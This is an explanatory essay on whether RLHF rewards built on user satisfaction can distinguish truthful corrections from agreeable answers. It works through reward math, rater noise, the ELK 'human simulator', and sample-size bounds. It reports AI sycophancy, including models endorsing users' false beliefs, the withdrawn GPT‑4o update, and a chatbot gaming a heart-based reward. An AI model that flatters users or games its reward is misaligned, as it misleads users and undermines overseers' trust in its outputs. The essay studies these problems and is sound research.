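# Can a reward based on user satisfaction tell truthful answers from agreeable ones?

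## What does it mean to reward a model for satisfying its users?

A chat model is a language model that developers train to answer messages. It first learns only to continue text. Developers then train it further on judgements of its answers, most often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, developers convert those judgements into a number for each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The number is called a scalar reward because it is a single quantity, with no separate marks for accuracy, clarity or tone.

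RLHF suits conversation because nobody has a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they like better. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, contrast conversation with tasks whose results can be checked automatically. Tests can check a program and proof-checking software can check a proof, so the reward for those tasks can track correctness directly. In conversation, the reward tracks which answers people prefer, and whether it also tracks the truth depends on why they prefer them.

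### Truth and agreement

Suppose a user writes that they have a cold and are going to take antibiotics to cure it, and asks how soon the pills will work. The user's belief is false, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. A message like this, in which the user states or implies something false, is a false-belief prompt. The agreeable answer endorses the belief, in this case by telling the user to expect an improvement within a few days. The truthful answer corrects it by explaining that antibiotics will not help with a cold, and suggests rest and fluids. Both answers are polite, fluent and about the same length.

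Agreement with the user and truth are separate properties of an answer, and all four combinations can occur. The names in the table come from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), which used a similar grid to sort model answers.

| | The user believes that antibiotics do not cure colds (true) | The user believes that antibiotics cure colds (false) |
|---|---|---|
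| The answer agrees | True answer: genuine agreement | False answer: sycophantic agreement |
| The answer disagrees | False answer: incorrect disagreement | True answer: correct disagreement |

When the user is right, the answer that agrees with them is also the true one, so a rater who cares only about agreement makes the same choice as a rater who cares only about truth. Their choices differ only when the user is wrong. This makes a preference for agreement easy to overlook in a large set of ratings. If nine in ten users were right about what they asserted, a rater who rewarded only agreement would still pick the true answer nine times in ten.

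The grid fits beliefs that are either true or false. Where there are more than two possible answers, a model can disagree with a mistaken user and still be wrong. In an example from Vennemeyer and colleagues, a user thinks that 18 − 12 is 5. A model that answered 7 would disagree with the user, but the correct answer is 6.

### What counts as satisfaction

"User satisfaction" can refer to at least four different quantities, and they need not move together.

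A user's immediate rating is the reaction they leave after reading an answer, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the "Love" reaction in Meta's chatbot, which users gave to about 0.1% of the model's messages. The hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving a chat model in live service, reports similar habits with the thumbs-up. Users tended to skip it when the model asked a useful clarifying question and to click it at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common. A thumbs-up on the antibiotics answer could therefore reflect relief or courtesy. It is unlikely to mean that the user checked the facts, since a user who could spot the error would not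 hold the belief.

The user's later judgement is what the same person thinks once the consequences are known. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the user's immediate rating in an online shopping task with 200 participants. Each participant had a requirement to meet, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to question a chatbot about products whose features were hidden. Half of them used a chatbot trained on feedback given right after the conversation by a language model standing in for a human judge. They rated the chatbot 3.74 out of 5 on average. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the average rating fell to 2.65. The regret rate, measured by whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64%.

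OpenAI drew a similar distinction after it withdrew an update to its GPT‑4o model in April 2025. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

Users' later judgements are better informed only when the outcome exposes the mistake. The shoppers learned whether they had bought the wrong thing. But someone who takes antibiotics for a cold will usually recover anyway, because colds clear up by themselves, and may well credit the pills. Continued use of a product is even weaker evidence that its answers are right. Han and colleagues found that when the share of a new user's first-day messages with hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This finding links hearts to continued use but doesn't show whether the answers were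 right.

Paid crowd-workers read two or more answers to a question they did not ask and mark the one they prefer, often under written guidelines. Han and colleagues object that these raters may not share real users' priorities, and give this as a reason to train on users' own reactions. When a prompt contains a false belief, however, a separate rater could help, since the rater may know, for example, that antibiotics do not cure colds. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might still favour the agreeable answer, either because the rater shares the misconception or because the rater knows better but chooses the answer that seems kinder to the user. The researchers conjecture, but do not test, that if shared misconceptions matter much, the bias towards agreeable answers should be strongest where the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers.

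The last of these is the reward model's score. People cannot rate all the answers that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model (also called a preference model), to predict their ratings or choices. Its score is a prediction of satisfaction, and can be accurate on average. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts and compared its mean score for each of ten versions of Meta's chatbot with the change in hearts that version received from live users. The correlation was 0.95. This correlation between averages shows that the score can tell a well-liked chatbot from a less-liked one, but not that it can tell the two antibiotics answers apart. Han and colleagues warn that the score, used alone, would mainly capture positive tone.

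### From choices to a number

A rater who compares two answers produces only a choice, and the reward has to be a number. Developers usually bridge the two with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y$ and $y'$,

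$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $r$ is the score, which later serves as the reward, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose 55% of raters prefer the agreeable antibiotics answer to the truthful one. To yield this percentage, the agreeable answer's score must be higher by the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.20. For a 75% majority, the difference is about 1.10, and for an even split it is zero. Only the differences matter, because adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

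Converting raters' votes into a reward discards why they chose an answer and how they disagreed. A vote for the agreeable answer counts the same whether the rater believed it, liked its tone or clicked in haste. A reward difference of 0.20 could mean that every rater is unsure and leans slightly toward the same answer, or that 55% are sure of one answer and 45% are sure of the other.

Some reward models are trained without comparisons. Han and colleagues trained a yes-or-no classifier on hearts. It also produces a scalar reward, which is the estimated probability that a message will receive a heart.

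### How the reward changes the answers

Before any optimisation, the model gives some answers more often than others. This starting distribution over answers is the base policy, written $\pi_{\text{base}}$. For example, a model asked many times about antibiotics and colds might correct the user in most of its answers and agree in the rest. Developers use the reward to shift those proportions in two main ways.

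One is further training. Developers look for a new policy $\pi$ that earns a high average reward, and they subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the new policy's answers. The second is a penalty containing the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when the two are identical. The smaller $\beta$ is, the heavier the penalty and the closer the model stays to where it began. The penalty is needed because a reward model is only an approximation, and a policy trained without the penalty tends to produce answers that score well for bad reasons. Han and colleagues ran into this problem when they optimized heavily for the heart-predicting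 reward and their model began ending its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

Best-of-N selection leaves the model unchanged. The system draws $N$ answers from the base policy, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score:

$$y^{*} = \underset{y_i \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}}{\arg\max}\; r(x,y_i).$$

With $N = 1$ this is the base policy. As $N$ grows, the selected answer tends to score higher, though it is always one the base policy could have produced. Both $\beta$ and $N$ therefore measure optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the process pushes towards high-reward answers.

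Developers also mix the two methods. Han and colleagues drew four answers at a time, kept the best and trained the model on it with a KL penalty. *CharacterFlywheel* judged models of user reactions too easy to exploit for direct training and used them only as extra scores when ranking candidate answers.

Commercial rewards rarely consist of satisfaction alone. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer among the things it considers when it sets reward signals, and notes that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The GPT‑4o update that it later withdrew had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI says the combined changes in that update weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. So a satisfaction signal can affect behaviour even when it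 is one of several signals, to the extent that its weight lets it override the others.

### Sycophancy, narrowly and broadly

Sycophancy in the narrow sense is a model's tendency to endorse a user's view even when that view is false. Shapira and colleagues measure it as the average rate at which a model agrees with the user across a set of false-belief prompts. The user can imply the belief without stating it, for example by asking which antibiotic works best for a cold. A model that recommends antibiotics for colds to everyone, whatever they believe, is ignorant rather than sycophantic. To separate ignorance from sycophancy, Vennemeyer and colleagues tested only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts when the user expressed no opinion.

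Many researchers use the word "sycophancy" more broadly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) apply it to any unwanted seeking of human approval. Their cases include assistants that gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to have written it. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with openly endorsing checkable errors, 30 with endorsing opinions, 12 with praise and 11 with validating emotions; some papers covered more than one. They also surveyed 106 experts, about 94% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts differed considerably over which behaviours count as sycophancy.

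The definition of sycophancy affects how models rank. Ye and colleagues point to two benchmarks that disagree about Google's Gemini. One tests whether models give way to factual objections, and it ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it tested. The other tests social validation in advice, and it ranked Gemini the least sycophantic. There is some evidence that these behaviours are also distinct inside the models. By adjusting a model's internal activations, Vennemeyer and colleagues could raise sycophantic agreement while barely changing praise or genuine agreement, although the effects were weaker outside their simple arithmetic and factual questions. In *Sycophantic Praise*, a later paper, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) note that a model can praise or agree with a user, doing either one without the other. For example, an assistant could compliment a user on a thoughtful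 question and then correct their belief that antibiotics treat colds.

Only the narrow sense gives a clean test of truth against agreement, because the facts settle which answer is right. Each kind of answer can be worded in many ways, so the test compares averages. The reward gap is the average reward of agreeable answers minus the average reward of truthful answers to the same prompt. A positive gap means the reward favors agreeable answers on average, and a gap of zero means it favors neither kind. The question is whether the gap is negative on false-belief prompts, which would mean that truthful answers receive the higher average reward.

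## If the two answers get the same rating, can training tell them apart?

If the truthful and the agreeable answer about antibiotics receive exactly the same reward, the reward gives no basis for training the model to favor one over the other.

1. The reward is the only measure of an answer's quality that enters training.
2. When two answers to the same prompt have equal rewards, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor.
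3. On some false-belief prompts, the truthful answer and the agreeable answer have equal rewards.
4. Therefore, on those prompts, training leaves the ratio of truthful to agreeable answers where the base policy had it.

Premise 1 describes a model trained only on satisfaction, so it would be false if the developers also rewarded checked facts. Premise 2 is a mathematical result about an idealised form of training. Premise 3 is an empirical claim about raters and reward models, and the conclusion applies only to prompts where that claim holds.

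### Why a tie leaves the odds unchanged

For a single prompt, the best policy is the one with the highest average reward after the KL penalty, among those whose probabilities add up to 1. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the standard device for maximising under a constraint, is enough to find it, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the steps. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero gives

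$$r(x,y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for the probability gives the best policy:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}.$$

Each answer keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another. For a truthful answer $y_T$ and an agreeable answer $y_A$,

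$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_T\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y_A\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_T\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_A\mid x)} \times \exp\Big(\beta\,\big[r(x,y_T) - r(x,y_A)\big]\Big).$$

If the rewards are equal, the exponent is zero and the last factor is 1 whatever the value of $\beta$, so more optimisation pressure makes no difference. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) also point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that weakening the penalty does not make the rarer of any two equally rewarded answers more likely relative to the other.

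For example, suppose the base policy corrects the user in 70% of its answers, agrees in 20%, and rambles without doing either in 10%. Correcting and agreeing each earn a reward of 1, and rambling earns 0. With $\beta = 2$, the trained model corrects the user 76.6% of the time, agrees 21.9% of the time and rambles 1.5% of the time. The odds of truthful to agreeable answers are 3.5 to 1 both before and after training, but agreeable answers become slightly more common because both kinds replace some of the rambling. A rise in the rate of agreement after training therefore does not by itself show that the reward favors agreement over truth.

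Best-of-N selection gives the same result. If both kinds of answer share the top score and the system breaks ties at random, the selected answer is truthful 3.5 times as often as it is agreeable, for any $N$.

The formula is exact for two particular answers, but each kind of answer comes in many wordings with different scores. The odds of a truthful answer over an agreeable one change by the ratio of the two groups' averages of $e^{\beta r}$. Shapira and colleagues use these averages to work out when training increases sycophancy. Two groups can have the same average reward but different averages of $e^{\beta r}$. Suppose every truthful answer scores 1, while half the agreeable answers score 0 and the other half score 2. Both groups average 1, so the reward gap is zero. When optimisation is weak, with $\beta = 0.1$, the odds hardly move, from 3.5 to 3.48. With $\beta = 1$ they fall to 2.27,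 because training concentrates on the agreeable answers that score 2. Equal average scores therefore approximate a strict tie, in which the scores themselves are equal, only when optimisation is weak.

Actual training can also depart from the formula, which Shapira and colleagues describe as what standard algorithms approximate when they run close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments on very simple models with a yes-or-no reward. For all eight random base models, nearly every output came to earn the reward, but the outputs became far less varied, so equally rewarded outputs cannot have kept their original proportions. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes.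 One reason is that, in the simplest gradient methods, the more often the model produces a rewarded answer, the more strongly training reinforces it. Of two equally rewarded answers, the one the model already gave more often can therefore gain on the other, whether or not it is true, at least until the penalty restores the balance.

### What decides the answer instead

If the two answers get exactly the same rating, the reward doesn't push the model toward either one. A model that corrected 99% of users before training still corrects nearly all of them afterwards, and the same holds for one that agreed with 99%. The result depends on the base policy, which reflects what the model learned earlier from text and from any previous rounds of training. Shapira and colleagues make a related point that even a reward that favors agreement has little to amplify if the base policy very likely gives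 the same answer whatever the user's view.

Changing the proportions deliberately doesn't necessarily help. To increase variety, GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good but rare answers until the trained model gives all good answers equally often. If "good" means highly rated, the method would treat both antibiotics answers as good. The model in the example above, which corrected the user 3.5 times as often as it agreed, would then agree about half the time.

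Other rewarded features can also affect which answer training favors. Raters who are indifferent between truth and agreement may still prefer confident or long answers, and either trait can be more common in one kind of answer. Suppose a confident tone earns an extra half point, and that 80% of agreeable answers but only 40% of corrections sound confident. With $\beta = 2$, the odds of truthful to agreeable fall from 3.5 to about 2.5. If raters preferred longer answers and corrections were usually longer, the odds would rise. Removing such a bonus would make the ratings equal again, but it would not create a preference for the truth.

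Noise in the ratings can also make training favor one answer. If ten raters choose between two answers that people like equally, they split exactly five to five only about a quarter of the time. A split of six to four gives the winner a Bradley-Terry score higher by 0.41. If the reward model reproduced that difference, training would multiply the odds by 1.5 with $\beta = 1$ and by 7.6 with $\beta = 5$. The split could favor the other kind of answer on another prompt, so the errors need not favor either kind on average, and a reward model fitted to a large set of ratings will smooth many of them out. On a particular prompt, though, training could still make one answer much more likely because of a single rater's choice.

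### Three causes of a tie

Two answers can tie because the ratings contain no information about truth, because averaging the ratings discards that information, or because the learner cannot represent it. These causes require different fixes.

**The ratings contain no information about truth.** Imagine two worlds that are alike except that antibiotics cure colds in one and not in the other. If the raters have no way of knowing which world they live in, they give the same ratings in both. A reward model fitted to those ratings will also be the same in both worlds, and so will the effect of training on a given base policy. A larger reward model, more ratings of the same kind or a different way of averaging them cannot change this. In information theory this is the data-processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot increase the information it contains about something else:

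$$I(\text{truth};\ \text{reward}) \;\le\; I(\text{truth};\ \text{ratings}).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help you predict the other. If the right-hand side is zero, the left-hand side must be zero too.

Uninformative ratings produce a tie only if the raters are also indifferent to agreement. If they like agreement, the agreeable answer scores higher in both worlds. Even when the ratings are uninformative, the model may have learned a great deal about viruses before anyone rated its answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that relevant knowledge is often present before a model reliably expresses it. If the model has already learned the fact, the ratings still give it no incentive to state it.

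**Averaging discards the disagreement between raters.** Suppose half the raters know that antibiotics do not treat colds and give the truthful answer 5 out of 5 stars. The other half believe the user, who says they do, and give it 1 star. Everyone gives the agreeable answer 3 stars. Both answers average 3, so a reward equal to the average treats them alike, even though the individual ratings differ. If raters instead choose between the two answers, half prefer the truthful one and half prefer the agreeable one, so the difference between their Bradley-Terry scores is also zero.

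Summarizing the ratings differently would break this tie, but not necessarily in favor of the truth. Scoring each answer by its share of ratings of 4 or more gives the truthful answer 50% and the agreeable answer 0%. Penalizing each answer for its share of ratings of 2 or less favors the agreeable answer. The ratings show that people disagree about only one of the answers, but people could disagree just as much about an offensive falsehood. To use the disagreement, developers need to know something about the people who disagree. If they could identify the informed half of the raters and tripled the weight of their ratings, the truthful answer would average 4 and the agreeable one would still average 3.

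**The reward model cannot represent the difference.** A reward model that measured only tone and length would give the two antibiotics answers the same score even if every rater chose the truthful one, since both answers are polite and about equally long. The raters' preference would be in the ratings and remain after averaging, but the model could not learn it.

### A learner with only one dial

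*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies a subtler failure of representation. A learner repeatedly chooses between agreeing with a mistaken user and correcting them, and receives a 1 if the user approves or a 0 if they disapprove. Agreeing earns approval with probability $p_S$, and correcting the user earns it with probability $p_H$. The learner has to infer these probabilities from experience.

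The learner is restricted to a single number, $\theta$, as its estimate of the chance that agreement earns approval, and it sets the chance for honesty to $1-\theta$. It cannot represent users who approve of both responses 80% of the time, because the two chances must add up to 1. Evidence that users like agreement therefore also counts as evidence that they dislike honesty.

If the learner agrees in a share $s$ of its answers, the belief that best fits its experience is

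$$\theta^{*} = s\,p_S + (1-s)(1-p_H).$$

The learner then agrees if $\theta^{*}$ is above one half and corrects the user if $\theta^{*}$ is below one half. Suppose users approve of honesty 80% of the time and of agreement 60% of the time. A learner that always agrees sees 60% approval, sets $\theta^{*}$ to 0.6, concludes that honesty would get only 40% approval, and keeps agreeing. A learner that is always honest sees 80% approval, sets $\theta^{*}$ to 0.2, and stays honest. With these approval rates, a learner keeps agreeing if it already agrees more than 75% of the time.

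Xu and colleagues call such a self-sustaining behavior a Berk-Nash equilibrium, a concept from economics. A behavior is in equilibrium if it is the best choice under the belief that best fits the data the behavior produces. Their main result is split into cases by whether each approval rate is above or below one half.

| Approval rates | Learner with a correct model of each rate | Learner with one number for both |
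|---|---|---|
| Honesty above one half, agreement below | Honest | Honest |
| Agreement above one half, honesty below | Agrees | Agrees |
| Both above one half | Chooses the higher rate | Can settle on either |
| Both below one half | Chooses the higher rate | Can alternate without settling |
| Exactly equal | Indifferent | Depends on the level: settles, alternates or is indifferent |

If both responses get 70% approval, for example, the one-number learner settles on whichever it already gives more than half the time. If both get 30%, it keeps switching, because each response usually gets disapproval, which counts in favor of the other. It is indifferent only at exactly 50%. The correct learner is indifferent whenever the approval rates are equal, which agrees with the odds formula.

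Xu and colleagues then tested six language models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. They gave each model a user's mistaken statement, such as that the earth is flat, and had it choose between AGREE and CORRECT. They instructed it to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to look at which choices had earned it, and the prompt included its last ten choices and their scores. They varied the two approval rates over a ten-by-ten grid and ran 50 rounds for each combination, repeated ten times.

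The results broadly matched the theory. Models were reliably honest when honesty usually earned approval and agreement usually did not. When both usually earned approval, models often became stuck on agreement, and outcomes varied widely between runs. When neither usually did, models switched between honesty and agreement most often.

These experiments are weak evidence about training, however, because they did not change any model's weights. They show how already trained models respond to a short record of successes and failures. A model could also produce the main pattern by following a much simpler rule, repeating a choice that has just earned approval and switching after one that has not. It would repeat the same choice many times in a row when both approval rates were high and switch constantly when both were low, without holding any belief about how agreement and honesty relate.

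There is also little reason to think that a large network is limited to one number. Xu and colleagues chose their belief model as a simple illustration, and they assume, without testing it, that trained models confuse satisfaction with agreement. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiments on internal activations, sycophantic agreement moved largely separately from genuine agreement, which suggests otherwise. The theory shows that a learner with a bad enough model of its raters can keep agreeing even when honesty earns more approval on average, but not that a scalar reward cannot favor truth. In Xu and colleagues' own benchmark, a learner that has the same scalar reward but models the two approval rates correctly chooses honesty whenever honesty has the higher rate.

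### When the reward counts both truth and agreement

A tie can also occur when the ratings are informative, the average reflects them accurately and the learner understands everything. Suppose the reward is one point for being true plus one point for agreeing with the user. A true answer that disagrees with the user and a false answer that agrees would then each get one point.

| What the user believes | Reward for the true answer | Reward for the false answer |
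|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Nothing stated | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Something false | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Other prompts show that the reward depends on both truth and agreement. When the user states no belief, the true answer earns more. When the user asks for support on a question of taste, such as whether green suits their kitchen, there is no fact to get right, and the answer that agrees earns more. A learner could work out the entire rule from these cases. On the antibiotics prompt, that rule would give the two answers one point each.

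Suppose truth adds $w_T$ to an answer's rating and agreement adds $w_A$. When a user believes something false, the truthful answer's advantage over the agreeable one is $w_T - w_A$. Data from other prompts can help estimate the two weights more precisely, but if the weights are equal, better estimates only confirm the tie. To break it, someone has to decide that truth should count for more. Developers could make that change if they knew which answers were true and which agreed with the user, but the total rating alone doesn't show how much came from each.

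A tie like this could easily go unnoticed, because training on the same reward improves accuracy on other prompts. Suppose the base policy gives the true answer 80% of the time on every prompt, and nine in ten users who state a belief are right. With $\beta = 1$, the model's accuracy rises to 96.7% when the user is right and stays at 80% when the user is wrong. Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 95.1%, with the whole gain coming from prompts where the user was already right.

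This calculation treats each prompt separately. A neural network uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on other prompts can change its answer about antibiotics, even though both answers there get the same reward. How the answer changes depends on which general rule the network learns. One rule is to tell the truth on factual questions and agree on questions of taste. Another is to agree with any view the user expresses and tell the truth when they express none. Under the additive reward, both rules earn the maximum on every prompt, including the false-belief ones, even though a model following the first rule corrects every mistaken user and a model following the second corrects none.

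### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave an earlier form of this argument in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written at the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. It predicts what a security camera will show after various actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted footage looks best. But a thief could replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. The system must in some sense take the tampering into account to predict the footage correctly. They therefore propose adding a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

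People can train the reporter only on cases they understand well enough to judge. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator reports what the predictor has worked out about the room. The human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the footage. If the people who label the training cases are never wrong, both reporters give the same answers and have "identical loss" (training error). They differ only later, when the tampering is good enough to fool a person.

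If raters do make mistakes in training, they favor the human simulator because it reproduces those mistakes, and they mark down the direct translator for being right. In the antibiotics case, a rater who shares the misconception would reward a model for predicting what the rater believes.

In the diamond example, Christiano and colleagues' reporters give the same answer during training and different answers later. With a false-belief prompt, the truthful and agreeable answers already differ during training but earn the same reward. The human simulator also isn't exactly a sycophant, since it reports what a person would conclude from the evidence, not what a particular user has just claimed. *Two challenges for ELK* describes a version closer to user satisfaction, in which a reporter leaves out complications that questioners don't know about and tells them a simpler story that will satisfy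 them.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether training would produce the human simulator or some other reporter, and they wanted a method that would work in the worst case. One idea was to let a person operate the security system, try to fool the other people watching, and then label what really happened. These labels would expose a reporter that copied the watchers. But a reporter that reasoned well enough within human concepts could also learn to match the operator's labels and still miss tampering that relied on physics no human understood.

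Others have tried to separate the reporters without new labels. One family of proposals relies on a human simulator containing machinery for predicting people, which someone could adapt to predict other human behavior. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, a human simulator scrambled so that it is hard to adapt to anything else. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating the predictor's knowledge, even the scrambled simulator could be simpler and faster than the honest reporter.

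Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider a model that learns from an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. If the engineer's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every sufficiently capable model learns to predict the engineer's verdict, mistakes included. "Sufficiently capable" is a demanding condition, because the model must respond optimally to any change in its environment. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some on harder code, a training method that doesn't favor one capable model over another may still produce one that predicts the engineer's verdict. The second theorem shows only that this can happen, not how likely it is, and it doesn't cover methods with a built-in bias toward honest models.

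### Can a single number represent the truth?

One objection to the tie argument is that a scalar reward can track truth. A reward of 1 for every true answer and 0 for every false one separates the two antibiotics answers. With $\beta = 2$, it would multiply the odds of the truthful answer over the agreeable one by about 7.4. Friedl and colleagues also allow that developers can reward true answers directly when the evaluator can observe the fact in question.

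The objection is correct, and it limits what the argument can show. The tie comes from premise 3, that the two answers have equal rewards, and not from using a single number as the reward. Giving each answer a single number is enough to rank them in any order, including by truth. Premise 3 can be false if the rewards come from a source with access to the facts.

But the rater's knowledge has to affect the rating. A doctor who rates the two antibiotics answers by how pleased the patient will be knows which one is true, but may still score them equally. A rating can also depend on the truth when the rater knew little at first, as when a shopper in Liang and colleagues' experiment found out whether the television met their requirement.

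A few informed raters can break a tie if the other raters' preferences don't offset theirs. Suppose 10% of raters know that antibiotics do not treat colds and always choose the truthful answer, while the other 90% choose at random. The truthful answer wins 55% of the comparisons and so gets the higher score. If the uninformed raters instead choose the agreeable answer five times out of nine, each answer wins half the comparisons. An exact tie therefore requires either raters with no overall preference or opposing preferences that balance, and a small change in who does the rating can tip that balance either way.

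## What happens when the ratings are close but not equal?

Exact ties are rare. If the ratings differ only slightly, developers need many comparisons to find out which answer people prefer. Training then amplifies the preference the reward model has learned, so even a slight preference can change most of the trained model's answers.

### How many comparisons reveal a small preference?

Suppose that on false-belief prompts 52% of raters prefer the truthful answer to the agreeable one. In a small sample, the majority could easily prefer the agreeable answer by chance. Probability theory gives a standard limit on that risk. If the comparisons are independent and each favors the truthful answer with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, then after $T$ comparisons

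$$P(\text{the majority favors the agreeable answer}) \le e^{-2T\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is 0.02. Lowering the bound to 1% takes $T = \ln(100)/(2 \times 0.02^2)$, or about 5,800 comparisons. If only 5% of prompts in ordinary traffic contain a false belief, developers need to collect about 115,000 comparisons to get that many useful ones. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples both numbers.

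| Raters who prefer the truthful answer | Comparisons on false-belief prompts | Comparisons in all, if 5% of prompts contain a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 23,000 | 460,000 |
| 52% | 5,800 | 115,000 |
| 55% | 920 | 18,400 |
| 60% | 230 | 4,600 |

The bound overstates how many comparisons are needed. With a 52% preference, about 3,400 would bring the risk down to 1%. But the table treats every comparison as independent, which understates the number needed when raters make the same mistakes. A thousand ratings from people who share the same few misconceptions contain less information than a thousand independent ones.

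The table also pools comparisons from many prompts to test whether raters generally prefer corrections. Finding out which answer they prefer on the antibiotics prompt alone would take 5,800 comparisons of those two answers. A reward model can avoid this by generalizing from other prompts, but only if it can detect that the user is wrong in each one. Otherwise, the few comparisons that separate truth from agreement will have little effect on its training, because most comparisons don't separate them.

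A 52% preference is also noisier than typical preference data. If raters split 52 to 48, two chosen at random would disagree about half the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a disagreement rate of 37% between raters in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons.

With many raters, even a slight preference for the agreeable answer can make the majority almost certain to choose it over the truthful one. If 52% of raters prefer the agreeable answer, a single rater picks the truthful one 48% of the time, but a majority of 5,800 raters picks it less than 1% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result for juries in 1785. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be right if each juror is right more often than not, but less likely if each is usually wrong.

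### When no number of comparisons is enough

Developers who don't know which way their raters lean face a harder problem. In the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) tries to work out how many comparisons a learner needs in that position. The learner could be in either of two worlds. A share $\alpha$ of prompts are "hard", and the worlds differ only in which answer to a hard prompt is better. Raters pick the better answer to a hard prompt with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in one world and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ in the other. On all other prompts they choose at random.

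Let $\gamma$ be the average reward that the learner loses by following the best policy for the wrong world. Gaikwad proves that after $n$ comparisons, any learner's expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa(\varepsilon)}, \qquad \kappa(\varepsilon) = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{artanh}(2\varepsilon).$$

$\kappa$ is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$. It measures how much information one comparison provides, on average, about which world the learner is in. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound falls to 1% of $\gamma$ after about 20,000 comparisons.

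A second theorem adds a flag that marks the hard prompts. Gaikwad concludes that the learner can then identify its world by taking a majority vote on those prompts alone. The 115,000 queries in the table for this theorem include every prompt the learner looks through, even those it skips, so raters would have to judge only the 5,800 flagged ones. If the flag caught only half of the hard prompts, the learner would have to look through 230,000.

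Together, the theorems suggest that enough ratings will eventually settle the matter. But the learner sees only which answer a rater chose, never whether it was the better one. In the antibiotics example, the two worlds look like this:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The better answer | "Antibiotics won't help" | "Antibiotics will help" |
| Raters who pick the better answer | 52% | 48% |
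| Raters who pick "Antibiotics won't help" | 52% | 52% |

The better answer and the raters' bias both flip between the two worlds, and the changes cancel out. The votes are therefore the same in both worlds and contain no information about the truth. With two possible answers, the learner's expected loss in the worse world is at least $\gamma/2$, however large $n$ is.

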